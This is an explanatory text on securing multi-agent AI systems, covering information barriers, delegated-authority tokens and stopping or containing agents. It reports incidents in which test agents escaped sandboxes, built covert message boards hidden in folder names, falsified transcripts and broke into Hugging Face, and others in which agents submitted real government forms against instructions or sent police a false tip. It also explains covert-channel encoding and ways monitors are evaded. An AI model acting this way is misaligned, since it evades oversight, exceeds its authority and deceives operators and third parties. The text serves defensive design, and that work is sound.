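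Under strict consistency, each check has to wait for the latest update. If a check locks the whole ledger for 20 milliseconds, the system can process at most 50 actions a second. That is far more than the retailer needs, but 1,200 agents that each act every ten seconds would take 120 actions a second. The ledger holds only tags and counters, so the bank could split it and use a separate lock for each deal.

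The records can also leak the information they are meant to protect. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the audit trail contains sensitive data, and suggest restricting access to the details more tightly than access to the tags and decisions. But the tags alone may be enough to reveal a secret takeover. A trader who learns that the advisory agent opened a file on company X already knows most of the secret, and the trading agent can learn the same thing from a refusal that names the barrier. The gate should give the trading agent a vague reason and send the real one to a compliance officer. Vague reasons may make the trading agent less likely to follow the rules, however, since the agent in the ActPlane tests followed them much more often after a refusal that included an explanation.

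Deciding when to clear the ledger is also difficult. If a tag disappears at the end of a task but the agent keeps its memory, the agent starts the next task with the knowledge but without the tag. If tags never expire, most agents will eventually be unable to work with the other side at all. The simplest solution is to delete the agent's working memory and its tags together.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

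In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with each agent in its own sandbox. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but they organised themselves through a shared service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container, and separate controls limited its network access. Many runs used the same internal package service with the same credential.

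In May, an agent in a training run could not get a file that its task required, so it left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and came to use the service as a message board. Their shared credential already let them write to the service, so they did not have to exploit a flaw.

The July board used a service that was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Before anyone had sent a message, an agent could find traces of other agents' package requests in the service's cache, and the permissions needed to install packages were enough to post a message. If a service stores something each time an agent makes a request, the agent is also writing to the service,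 even though a designer might well classify installing a package as reading.

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team noticed an agent using the board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the board |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network led responders to the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
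| 5 July | The service had failed under heavy traffic, and responders found that agents had administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted requests |

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board, or how much the communication mattered, when they dealt with the July failure. The repair addressed a compromised server. Tests resumed on 7 July with agents still sharing a service, and by the next day the agents had built a new board on it. They put messages in folder names instead of file contents, so a filter that searched files would have missed them.

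METR reports that more than 50 agents found the new board within a few hours and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alert that led to a full investigation until 19 July. The next day, responders disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used to communicate.

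The partition arithmetic above would understate this kind of failure because it treats a connection only as a way for a compromise to spread. Here, connection also made the group more capable. METR found that agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents were also far from independent. OpenAI found that some of its models, including the main one in the attack, had occasionally learned to use improvised channels during training, so many copies started with the same habit.

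Impossible tasks also contributed. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (about 22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Removing them, or giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task cannot be done, would probably make agents less likely to search for other routes, but it would not confine an agent that searched anyway.

OpenAI has since removed the package service from the research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with independent network controls at the sandbox and around the wider cluster. It is isolating, restricting or replacing any other service those sandboxes can reach. Under its new procedure, which also covers when staff must halt a test, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs will trigger escalation. OpenAI also plans to train models to resist messages that arrive through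 unverified channels.

These changes address the right weakness, but the evidence that they work comes from OpenAI. METR's investigation did not cover the company's response or its planned repairs. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that judgement with hindsight about a known case. The reliability of the records that monitors use may also be disputed. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, whereas OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records.

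Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI later found agents using public wiki pages outside the company as boards for the same purpose. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about various effects of its models' behaviour, but its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face break-in as the most severe case it has identified.

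### Why unintended channels are hard to remove

An unintended channel can exist wherever one agent can change something that another can observe. Deleting a message board removes one channel, but agents can also pass information through names, file sizes, error messages and response times, as in the covert channels Lampson described. Designers can rarely list every property of each shared resource, even when they can list the resources themselves.

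Permitted channels can also carry hidden information. If Reader submits ten claims to the queue, it can arrange them in about 3.6 million orders, which is enough to encode almost 22 extra bits even when every field is correct. The queue can prevent this by sorting the claims by the time the emails arrived. Reader could still encode information in when it submits them, so the queue would have to release messages at fixed times. Each measure reduces how much hidden information can pass but makes the system a little slower or more complicated.

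How narrow a channel must be depends on what an agent might send through it. At one bit per second, a one-megabyte program would take about three months to transfer, so agents could not share tools as they did in the OpenAI case. But a random 16-character password contains about 105 bits and would get through in under two minutes. Even slow channels therefore pose a serious risk of leaking small secrets, and the best protection is to keep those secrets away from the agents, as the retailer does by leaving the payment key with the adapter.

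Operators can greatly restrict an agent's access to a package service. Before a job starts, ordinary software can copy a fixed set of packages into the sandbox, so the agent sends no requests while it works. The retailer's scripts need few packages and could easily run this way. The engineers' coding agent may need packages that nobody predicted. It could have its own copy of the service, with an engineer approving additions, but 20 such agents would need 20 copies, and each copy would need a source of updates.

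Even then, sandboxes on one machine share hardware, so agents can still pass information through load and timing. Giving every agent its own hardware would remove those channels, but few businesses would pay for that to handle refunds. Monitoring can catch some of the remaining communication, for instance by raising an alarm when an agent creates oddly named folders or repeatedly requests packages that do not exist. OpenAI is adding decoys that serve as tripwires. Such alarms are better at detecting a crude message board than a few bits hidden in the timing of ordinary work.

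## Passing authority between agents and organisations

A message between agents can carry authority as well as information. When Reader passes on a customer's claim, Accounts receives only the information that somebody wants a refund. An instruction from the support manager to pay a refund may also give Accounts permission it did not have before. The service that receives the resulting request has to determine which agent is calling, whom it acts for and what it is allowed to do.

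### Three separate facts

Suppose the payment adapter receives a refund request. Authentication establishes that the request came from Accounts rather than from Reader or an outsider. A delegation record establishes that Accounts is acting for the support manager. Authorisation determines whether Accounts may pay this refund on the manager's behalf.

An adapter needs the identities of both the agent and the person the agent acts for, so that it can treat a request on behalf of the manager differently from one on behalf of a temporary worker, and can distinguish the manager's own actions from a program's.

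*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an access token with separate fields to identify the agent and the user or system it acts for. The agent presents this token to a service as proof of its authority. The service decides whether to allow the request based on both identities, the token's other fields and its own policy.

None of this shows that the agent is behaving well. Accounts has the same identity after a hostile email has hijacked it.

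### Using a person's account or having its own

The simplest arrangement is for an agent to use its user's account. The agent then has the same access as the user, so nobody has to set up new permissions, and if the user loses access to a folder, the agent does too. This suits a coding agent on a laptop, which needs the developer's own tools and files.

*Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), acknowledges that this is convenient but warns that the agent can then impersonate the user and has far more access than most tasks need. If Accounts used the manager's password, the log would show the manager paying every refund. The manager could not prove otherwise, and the retailer could not shut Accounts out without changing the manager's password.

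If Accounts has its own identity, the retailer can give it narrower permissions and can log its actions and withdraw its access separately. But an agent with its own standing permissions may have more access than the person using it, which makes it a confused deputy. A temporary worker could ask it to summarise payment records that the worker is not allowed to open. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) raises a harder version of this problem, in which an agent combines data from several sources and somebody has to decide how sensitive the combination is and whether the user may see it.

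The retailer can avoid most of these problems by giving the agent its own identity and also requiring it to act under a person's authority:

permitted actions = (what the agent may do) ∩ (what the person may do) ∩ (what the person delegated)

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. The temporary worker's request fails because the worker may not read payment records, even though the agent may. This adds administration, since the retailer has to register each agent, name an owner for it and manage its credentials.

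### A refund delegated twice

At 2 pm, the support manager authorises an agent, Accounts, to refund one customer, Anna, up to $500 before 5 pm. Accounts normally needs a signature for refunds above $200, and this authorisation counts as one. Before paying, Accounts asks another agent, Checker, to find out whether Anna has already had a refund on the order. Checker needs only read access to her records for a few minutes. The values below are invented.

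| Field | Manager's own authority | Token for Accounts | Token for Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting for | – | Support manager | Support manager |
| Agent | – | Accounts | Checker, at the request of Accounts |
| Customer | Any | Anna | Anna |
| Actions | Read, refund | Read, refund | Read |
| Refund limit | $5,000 | $500 in total | None allowed |
| Systems | Orders and payments | Orders and payments | Orders |
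| Valid | While employed | 2:00 to 5:00 pm | 2:10 to 2:15 pm |
| Further delegation | Yes | Yes, read-only | No |

Authority may shrink at each step but never grow. Each token can permit only actions that the previous one permitted (Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ Aₖ, where Aₖ is the set of actions that the token at step k permits). If Accounts had asked for Checker's five-minute token at 4:58 pm, the token would have lasted only two minutes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this narrowing of authority scope attenuation. Like the six government agencies, it also recommends a fresh check at every privileged action.

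Software outside the agents has to enforce the rule. If Checker follows a hostile note in Anna's order history and tries to pay her $400, the payment adapter rejects the request because Checker's token only allows it to read data in the order system.

The rule alone does not limit total spending, just as separate permits did not enforce the daily refund limit. If Accounts could pass on the power to pay and gave two helpers a $500 token each, the helpers could together pay Anna $1,000. The adapter has to count payments made with both tokens against the manager's grant.

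The rule also does not limit influence in the other direction. Checker cannot pay anyone, but if it wrongly reports that Anna has had no earlier refund, Accounts may pay her twice. Checker's report needs a provenance label like any other message.

### Why a valid token can accompany a wrong request

Suppose the manager wrote, "Anna's lamp arrived broken, please sort it out." The lamp cost $40, but Accounts refunds the whole $480 order, including a table that arrived intact. The token is genuine, has not expired, and covers the agent, the customer and the amount, so the adapter pays.

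The mistake arose in turning the manager's sentence into a request, and the token doesn't record what the manager meant. Kasselman and colleagues call the task an agent receives its mission. They expect a planning step to translate the mission into the access it requires, but leave that translation outside their specification. A signature can show that nobody has altered the grant since it was signed, but it can't show that the grant or its use matches what the manager said.

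With a narrower token that allowed only $40 for the lamp, the adapter would have refused the refund for the table. But issuing such a token requires knowing the right action in advance, and agents are most useful when nobody knows it. Booth and colleagues list as open questions how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions are hard to predict, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

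Better records of consent are another partial answer. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) proposes combining delegation over several steps with evidence of the user's consent. Such evidence would not have stopped the refund, but if it included the text the manager approved, the retailer could later establish whether the manager had agreed to $480 or only to "sort it out".

Kasselman and colleagues add that a click in the agent's own interface does not count as authorisation. The click has to lead to a grant from an authorisation server, a separate service that issues tokens. Otherwise, a compromised harness could report an approval that nobody gave.

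### How systems issue and narrow tokens

OAuth 2.0 is the standard that lets a person give a calendar app access to their calendar without revealing a password. In the refund system, it would work as follows:

1. Accounts sends the manager to the authorisation server with a description of the access it needs.
2. The manager logs in there and approves the request.
3. The server returns a one-time code to Accounts.
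4. Accounts proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for a token.

Passing authority to Checker requires an extension called token exchange. The authorisation server receives Accounts' token and issues a different one for Checker. The new token can also record the chain of agents, and the server's policy must ensure that it is narrower than Accounts' token. Kasselman and colleagues advise tools against forwarding the tokens they receive, because this increases the risk of theft. Accounts could forward its own token more easily than exchange it, but that would also give Checker the power to pay refunds.

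In step 4, Accounts needs to prove which program it is, and it can do this with a workload identity. Under SPIFFE, a widely used framework, the platform that runs Accounts checks facts such as where and how the program is running, then issues a short-lived credential tied to a secret cryptographic key. Accounts proves its identity by using that key. An ordinary API key doesn't prove who is calling, because it is a fixed string that works for anyone who copies it. Kasselman and colleagues also require designers to keep all credentials away from the language model.

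Capability tokens let an agent narrow its authority without contacting a server. A well-known design from 2014, the macaroon, uses a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. If K is a secret key held by the order system, the codes are:

s₀ = HMAC(K, "grant 83: Anna's orders")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only")

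s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires 2:15 pm")

Accounts holds s₀, adds the two restrictions, and gives Checker the three texts and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The order system recomputes the codes from K and accepts the token only if the result matches s₂ and the request obeys both restrictions. Checker can add a restriction by computing s₃, but it cannot remove either of the existing two, because that would require s₀ or s₁.

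This is fast and works when the authorisation server is down. However, the retailer has no central record of the delegation until somebody uses the token, and a thief can use a stolen copy unless the design also ties the token to a key. Any service that verifies a macaroon needs K, which makes macaroons awkward to share across companies. Later designs avoid this with public-key signatures.

South and colleagues combined several of these ideas in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their framework extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in, with credentials that identify the agent and link it to the person who delegated the task. They also propose translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can inspect. The manager can then notice that "sort it out" has been translated as $500, but only by reading the rule.

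| Mechanism | What it establishes | Who narrows the authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | A person or system has granted an agent access | Authorisation server | Published standard |
| Token exchange | An agent has a new token based on an earlier one | Authorisation server | Published standard |
| SPIFFE | Which program is calling | Nobody, because it covers identity only | Open specification, widely deployed |
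| WIMSE | Which program is calling, across different systems | Nobody, because it covers identity only | Emerging standard |
| Transaction tokens | Authority for one transaction with fixed details | Token issuer | In development |
| Macaroons | The holder has a grant with certain restrictions | Any holder | Published research design |
| Authenticated delegation | Which agent is acting and for whom | The person and the authorisation server | Research proposal |

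Transaction tokens resemble the single-action permits described earlier, because a change in the amount makes them invalid.

### The state of the standards

Published standards already cover much of what the retailer needs inside its own systems, but none yet specifies how to combine them for agents. Kasselman and five colleagues, from companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the identity provider Okta, attempt this without inventing new protocols. Their document is an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft, not a standard, and the July 2026 version expires in January 2027. They acknowledge that the existing protocol is poorly suited to asking a person for confirmation midway through a task. The draft on consent evidence, which lists Xue of Alibaba as an author, is a first version, also from July 2026.

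The IETF also considered forming a group for agent protocols at a meeting in Vienna on 23 July, recorded in IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). The shows of hands were not binding, and according to the draft minutes, consensus is to be determined on the mailing list. The scope proposed in IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* includes independent identities for agents and tokens limited to specific operations, but leaves extensions of existing protocols to the groups that maintain them.

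A narrower IETF working group already exists to help automated programs prove their identity to websites meant for people. Its remit excludes reputation, interfaces between agents, and authentication of the program's user. If the group succeeds, the retailer's website could verify which agent is visiting but not which customer sent it.

NIST's project is at an early stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published the draft concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI". NIST has released a summary of the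 comments and an online resource hub, but has not yet released a draft project description. It plans to produce a practice guide based on systems it builds in its laboratories with commercial products.

The concept paper limits the first phase to agents inside enterprises. It postpones external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones the retailer can control least.

### Three tiers of shared control

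In a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort systems by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, either by agreement among themselves or as a condition of using a platform. In open environments, agents interact with no shared authority.

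Applied to refunds, the tiers might look like this:

| Control | Singular: the retailer's own agents | Federated: a claims platform shared with couriers | Open: customers' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The retailer issues every credential | The platform vouches for each company's agents | Only agents that adopt a common standard can prove theirs |
| Narrowing | The retailer enforces it at every step | Each company enforces it on its own systems, under the platform's rules | The retailer can enforce it only on its own systems |
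| Meaning of terms | One policy | A vocabulary in the agreement | No shared definitions |
| Logs | One record of the whole task | Signed records that the companies can join | The retailer's side only |
| Disputes | An internal decision | An agreed process | Ordinary legal remedies, if the retailer can find the other party |
| Limits on the retailer's agents | Available | Available | Available |

Only the last row stays the same. The retailer can always keep the payment key in its adapter, restrict Mailer's recipients and confine Reader, whoever it is dealing with.

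A company can also be in a different tier from the one it assumes. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers stops being singular when a customer sends an agent instead. The retailer controls Reader, Accounts and Mailer, but an email Reader opens may come from an agent that can write a hundred more and adapt each one to the replies it gets.

#### When companies lack a common policy

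Suppose a courier's agent tells Accounts that a claim is "authorised". The courier means that its staff have confirmed the damage, but in the retailer's policy the word means that a manager has approved payment. The message has a valid signature and the right format, so Accounts pays a refund that no manager has approved.

Reid and colleagues propose that the companies define such terms in their agreement. They also propose that both agents send a structured statement of the transaction's terms before either side commits, so that people or software can compare the two statements. In this case, the courier's statement would read "damage confirmed" and the retailer's "pay $4,000", and the mismatch would stop the payment.

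Using tokens across organisations also requires an existing agreement between them. To use the courier's claims system, Accounts would first exchange its token for a signed grant from the retailer's authorisation server. It would then present the grant to the courier's server, which would issue its own token under its own policy. This works only if the courier's server already trusts the retailer's, so a company unknown to the courier cannot use this method.

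#### Logs that conflict

Suppose the retailer's log contains a message from the courier's agent confirming the damage, and the courier's log doesn't. Each company controls its own records and has a reason to prefer its own version.

The report's remedy combines a shared identity system, a shared log that nobody can alter undetected, and a signature from each participant on the records of its own agents. Kasselman and colleagues propose that each entry identify the agent, the person or system behind it, the action, the decision, the time and a common transaction number, so that investigators can match the two sides' records. Reid and colleagues caution that a signature commits the courier to its record but does not show that the record is true. Two signed logs can still disagree, so the agreement also has to specify which evidence counts.

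#### Liability

An example in the report shows why companies need to settle liability early. A company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Inside one company, this error could be reversed, but here the supplier has a completed deal, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

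The proposed controls are to reconfirm authority before committing, have a person review large purchases, and allow a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. The agreement should also allocate liability and name arbitrators. Since nobody can punish an agent or make it pay, each agent needs an identifiable party who answers for it. Reid and colleagues don't say how companies should divide a loss, and they make no policy recommendations.

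#### Unknown counterparties

In an open environment, the retailer may not know whom an agent represents, or even whether it is dealing with an agent. Reid and colleagues recommend assuming that any counterparty may be hostile, even one that seems cooperative. Good conduct is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because an agent can behave well through many small transactions and then cheat on a large one. A reputation system helps only if an agent cannot return under a new name.

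A company can restrict its agent to a narrow task with few tools, or it can take the opposite approach and deploy a more general agent that follows voluntary standards and verifies that other agents do too. The second design allows more kinds of work but depends on public infrastructure that the company does not control. Proof that another agent follows a standard also doesn't show that its claims, such as one about a broken lamp, are true.

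A counterparty can sometimes move an agent off a governed platform, for example by persuading it to continue a conversation on an outside service where the platform's rules and logs no longer apply. The report proposes restricting the agent to a list of permitted connections. The agent should treat any address a counterparty supplies only as text and should not connect to it.

Reid and colleagues present their controls as options for companies to consider, and they do not measure how well the controls work together. Many of the controls for the higher tiers are meant for systems that barely exist yet. In consultations up to mid-2026, they found that companies rarely connected agents to one another deliberately, and that most public-facing agents had tightly limited tasks.

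A retailer that handles refunds has little reason to choose the broader design. It can let a customer's agent submit a claim through a fixed form and, after the customer logs in, check the status of an order. Refunds would go only to the original card, so an impostor could submit a false claim but could not redirect the money.

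## Stopping agents and undoing their effects

Gates, sandboxes and narrow tokens will sometimes let a harmful action through, and somebody then has to stop the agent and repair the damage. Suppose that at 3 pm the support manager notices Accounts paying refunds on orders that nobody has complained about. Much of the agent's work can continue even after someone ends its process, the running program that contains the agent's loop.

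### What ending the process leaves active

- A script that Accounts scheduled for midnight will still run at midnight.
- Checker, the helper that Accounts started, is a separate process with its own token.
- The payment provider may keep a session open until it times out.
- A token valid until 5 pm works until then for any program with a copy, unless the receiving service checks for revocation.
- The adapter will accept a permit issued at 2:59 pm until 3:14 pm.
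- Reader's claims are still waiting in the queue.

The queue is a particular problem because many systems automatically restart a failed process. A new copy of Accounts would start on the next claim in the queue, perhaps with the same hostile text in its saved memory.

Interruptibility is the ability to halt an agent while it is working. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists it as one of ten principles for managing agents. The principles are shared guidance and impose no legal duty. The report lists interruptibility separately from human oversight, and the retailer needs both. A manager who must sign every refund above $200 oversees those refunds but may have no way to halt a run of $40 ones. The report also spreads responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects.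 The retailer can't stop everything alone, because it controls its own permits and queue but only the payment provider can end the provider's session.

### A stopping order

A sensible order removes the agent's authority before it ends the process:

1. Refuse new permits. The gate and the authorisation server stop issuing permits and tokens, and the adapter stops accepting permits it has not yet used. Staff can do this in seconds and reverse it if the alarm was false.
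2. Revoke the credentials that the agent, its helpers and its scheduled jobs hold. This also covers routes that bypass the gate.
3. Close network routes, which cuts open sessions and stops data from leaving. The route that carries logs should stay open.
4. Pause the queues without deleting their contents, because most of the waiting claims are probably genuine.
5. Stop the processes, including child agents, scheduled jobs and the software that restarts them.
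6. Preserve the evidence before anyone cleans up or restarts the system.

Changing the order can undo some of the work. If staff revoke a token while the authorisation server is still issuing new ones, the agent can request another. If they cut off one machine's network access but leave the credentials valid, a copied token still works from a machine they have overlooked. If they stop Accounts before pausing the queue, the queue may deliver a half-finished claim to a new copy of Accounts, which could pay the customer again.

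The order has two exceptions. If private data is leaving, staff should close the network first, because revoking a payment token does not stop a file transfer. They also have to start preserving evidence before step 5, because ending a process erases its memory and some sandboxes delete their files at the same time. They can freeze the process, copy its memory and disk, and then end it.

The adapter's own payment key should keep working unless somebody has stolen it, because the retailer may need it to cancel refunds that have not yet gone out.

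### The cost of delay

The number of actions an agent takes before it stops depends on its speed and on three delays:

exposure = action rate × (detection time + decision time + revocation time)

Fifty agents that each take two actions a minute take 100 actions a minute in total. They take 1,500 actions before they stop if the delays add up to 15 minutes, and 100 if the delays add up to one minute.

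Suppose detecting the problem takes ten of the 15 minutes, a person's decision takes four and revoking access takes one. Revoking access twice as fast would prevent 50 actions, while automating the decision would prevent 400. Detecting the problem in five minutes would prevent 500.

Detection can take months. Anthropic reported on 9 September 2026 that in August it had found a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier review had missed the relevant transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged.

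Decisions can also be slow, as when OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

Only some of the exposed actions do harm. If one in 1,000 of the retailer's 10,000 daily actions is a false $40 refund, an hour's delay costs about $17 and ten weeks' delay costs $28,000. A minor fault can therefore cost more than a dramatic one if it goes unnoticed for long enough.

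### How much to stop

The retailer doesn't have to stop everything. It can also let software make the decision.

| Response | What still works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Only what staff can do by hand | Genuine customers wait, and tasks stop halfway |
| Isolating Accounts | Reader and Mailer | The fault has already reached another agent |
| Removing Accounts' power to pay | Lookups and answers to customers | The harm comes from a permission that remains |
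| Automatic circuit breaker | Everything outside the part it cuts off | False alarms, and harm too slow to trigger it |

A circuit breaker is software that cuts off an agent or a tool when a measurement, such as refunds per minute, passes a threshold. It removes the decision delay, but the threshold is hard to choose. A breaker that trips at 20 refunds in ten minutes would stop a runaway loop quickly but would not react to five false $40 refunds an hour, which cost $4,800 a day. An attacker could also trip the breaker by sending a burst of claims, so the retailer may prefer one that removes only the ability to pay. A person should find the cause before resetting the breaker.

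Anthropic now uses a classifier as a circuit breaker in its evaluations. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, the classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic built it after a much broader stop. On 23 July 2026, the day it began reviewing transcripts, the company found signs that Claude might have reached the internet and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations. It did this before it knew exactly what had happened, and identified three incidents the next day. External evaluations of unreleased models stayed paused for several weeks. OpenAI similarly suspended its main training for almost two weeks after an agent reached the web on 20 September, according to TechCentral.ie's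 *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

Stopping one agent can also disrupt the work of others. If Checker stops while Accounts is waiting for it to confirm whether Anna has already had a refund, Accounts should not pay. If Accounts treats the missing answer as "no earlier refund", it might pay her twice. If Mailer stops after Accounts has paid, Anna hears nothing and may write again, and Reader then passes on a second claim for the same lamp. The retailer therefore needs a list of which agents rely on which, and a safe response for each agent when an answer does not arrive.

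### MI9's graduated containment

In finance, an abrupt stop can be worse than the original fault. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, give the example of a trading agent that somebody terminates partway through a set of trades, which could leave the bank holding a risk that the remaining trades would have offset. Stopping an agent that oversees risk could leave a whole trading desk unsupervised. Their framework, developed at the bank Barclays, tries four levels of containment before termination:

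1. Monitoring. The agent continues, but the system records more of its activity and a person checks high-risk decisions.
2. Planning intervention. The agent finishes its current task but cannot start new plans or change its goals until somebody has reviewed it.
3. Tool restriction. The system withdraws some kinds of tool or replaces them with safer ones, such as read-only access.
4. Execution isolation. The agent moves to a controlled environment where tool calls return realistic responses but have no effect.

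At the second level, Accounts could finish the refund it had started but not take another claim. The fourth level needs care when agents work together, because if Accounts receives a simulated "refund paid" and passes it to Mailer, Mailer will email a real customer about a refund that was never paid. Isolation therefore has to cover the agent's messages as well as its tools.

Three detectors help choose the level of containment. The first checks whether an agent's permissions still suit its current goal, the second tracks sequences of events, and the third compares the agent's behaviour with how it usually pursues the same goal. If Accounts normally looks up an order before each refund and stops doing so, the third detector could raise an alarm even though each refund is within the rules. Containment also extends to agents linked by delegation, so restricting Accounts may mean restricting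 Checker too.

The sequence detector can report a violation too late to prevent it. In one example, a bank transfer starts a 60-second timer, and the system reports a violation if no manager approves the transfer in that time. Unless something holds the transfer while the timer runs, the money may leave before the system reports the violation.

More capable agents face stricter containment for the same violation. Wang and colleagues score each agent from 0 to 3 on twelve capabilities, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity between sessions, then divide the total by 36 to get an index. An agent that scores 2 on every capability has an index of 0.67, which puts it in the third of four tiers.

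The index does not include money, so Accounts would score the same whether its refund limit was $40 or $4,000. Wang and colleagues list financial exposure and ease of recovery as separate factors, and each organisation must set its own thresholds for them.

The MI9 evaluation used 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of which contained no attack. The comparison systems combined Open Policy Agent with one of two monitoring tools, OpenTelemetry or LangSmith.

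| System | Violations detected | Violation attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MI9 | 99.8% | 57.8% |
| OpenTelemetry with Open Policy Agent | 94.0% | 11.6% |
| LangSmith with Open Policy Agent | 68.5% | 2.0% |

MI9 blocked far more attempts than either alternative, but about two in five still succeeded. When the action is a refund or an email, the share that succeeded matters more than the near-perfect detection rate.

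The evidence is also weak. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and scored the results, so the figures are limited evidence of how MI9 would perform with live agents. MI9's lead over the OpenTelemetry system is 5.55% in the text but 5.83 percentage points in the results. The evaluation did not test whether four levels of containment cause less damage than an immediate shutdown, which is the main argument for having them.

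Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 needs detailed records of an agent's planning and memory, which some agent software does not provide. They add that attackers could target MI9 itself, and that nobody has yet tested it against such attacks.

### Rollback, compensation and permanent effects

Once the agents have stopped, the retailer can start repairing the damage. Rollback restores an earlier state. Compensation leaves the original action in place and adds a new one to offset it, but some effects can't be rolled back or offset.

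| Effect | Type of recovery | What staff can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts overwrites Anna's address in the database | Rollback | Restore the old address from the log | A parcel already on its way to the wrong address |
| Accounts refunds $40 to the wrong customer | Compensation | Ask the bank to recall the money, or ask the customer to return it | Fees, or the whole loss if nobody cooperates |
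| Mailer sends Anna's order history to Ben | None | Tell Anna, and ask Ben to delete the email | Ben may have read or copied it |

Even a database edit can be hard to roll back cleanly. If staff restore the noon backup at 3 pm, they also erase three hours of genuine orders. They can instead reverse only the changes Accounts made, but this requires a log of each old value. They also have to check whether somebody has since corrected the address, because restoring the old value would undo the correction.

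Compensation is a new action that can itself go wrong, so reversing a refund needs a permit and an idempotency key, just as the refund did. A person or ordinary software should request the reversal, because the Accounts agent may repeat whatever mistake caused the problem.

When the retailer adds a tool, an engineer can record how to reverse the tool's effect, who has to cooperate and how long reversal remains possible. If the effect can't be reversed, the gate can require approval or hold the action for a while.

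### Delaying an effect so that somebody can cancel it

Mailer's emails could wait in an outbox for ten minutes before the email system sends them. Until then, cancelling one means deleting a row in a table. If the hold lasts d minutes and the retailer needs T minutes to detect a fault, decide and stop the release, the number of effects that escape is:

action rate × (T − d), or zero if d is at least T

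For the fifty agents above, with a T of 15 minutes, a ten-minute hold reduces the number of outside effects that escape from 1,500 to 500, and a 15-minute hold reduces it to zero. Cordon also holds outside effects, but until a whole task has passed its checks.

The hold works only if the agent can't control the outbox and the stopping procedure pauses it. If the outbox isn't paused, the emails still go out on schedule after Mailer has stopped. The gate should also recheck each action when it is released, as it does after waiting for a person's approval. These measures help only if someone looks for problems during the hold.

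### Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions on live websites that no practical hold would have caught in time. It groups them into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, working around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link shorteners to get around limits in a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

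Search Engine Journal reports that in many of the cases, the agent faced an unclear or impossible task and kept going when it should have stopped. One unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of another form but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

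The same model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while generating and performing example tasks on random webpages. Its instructions forbade logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The tip claimed the sender had seen someone matching the description, although the page described no suspect.

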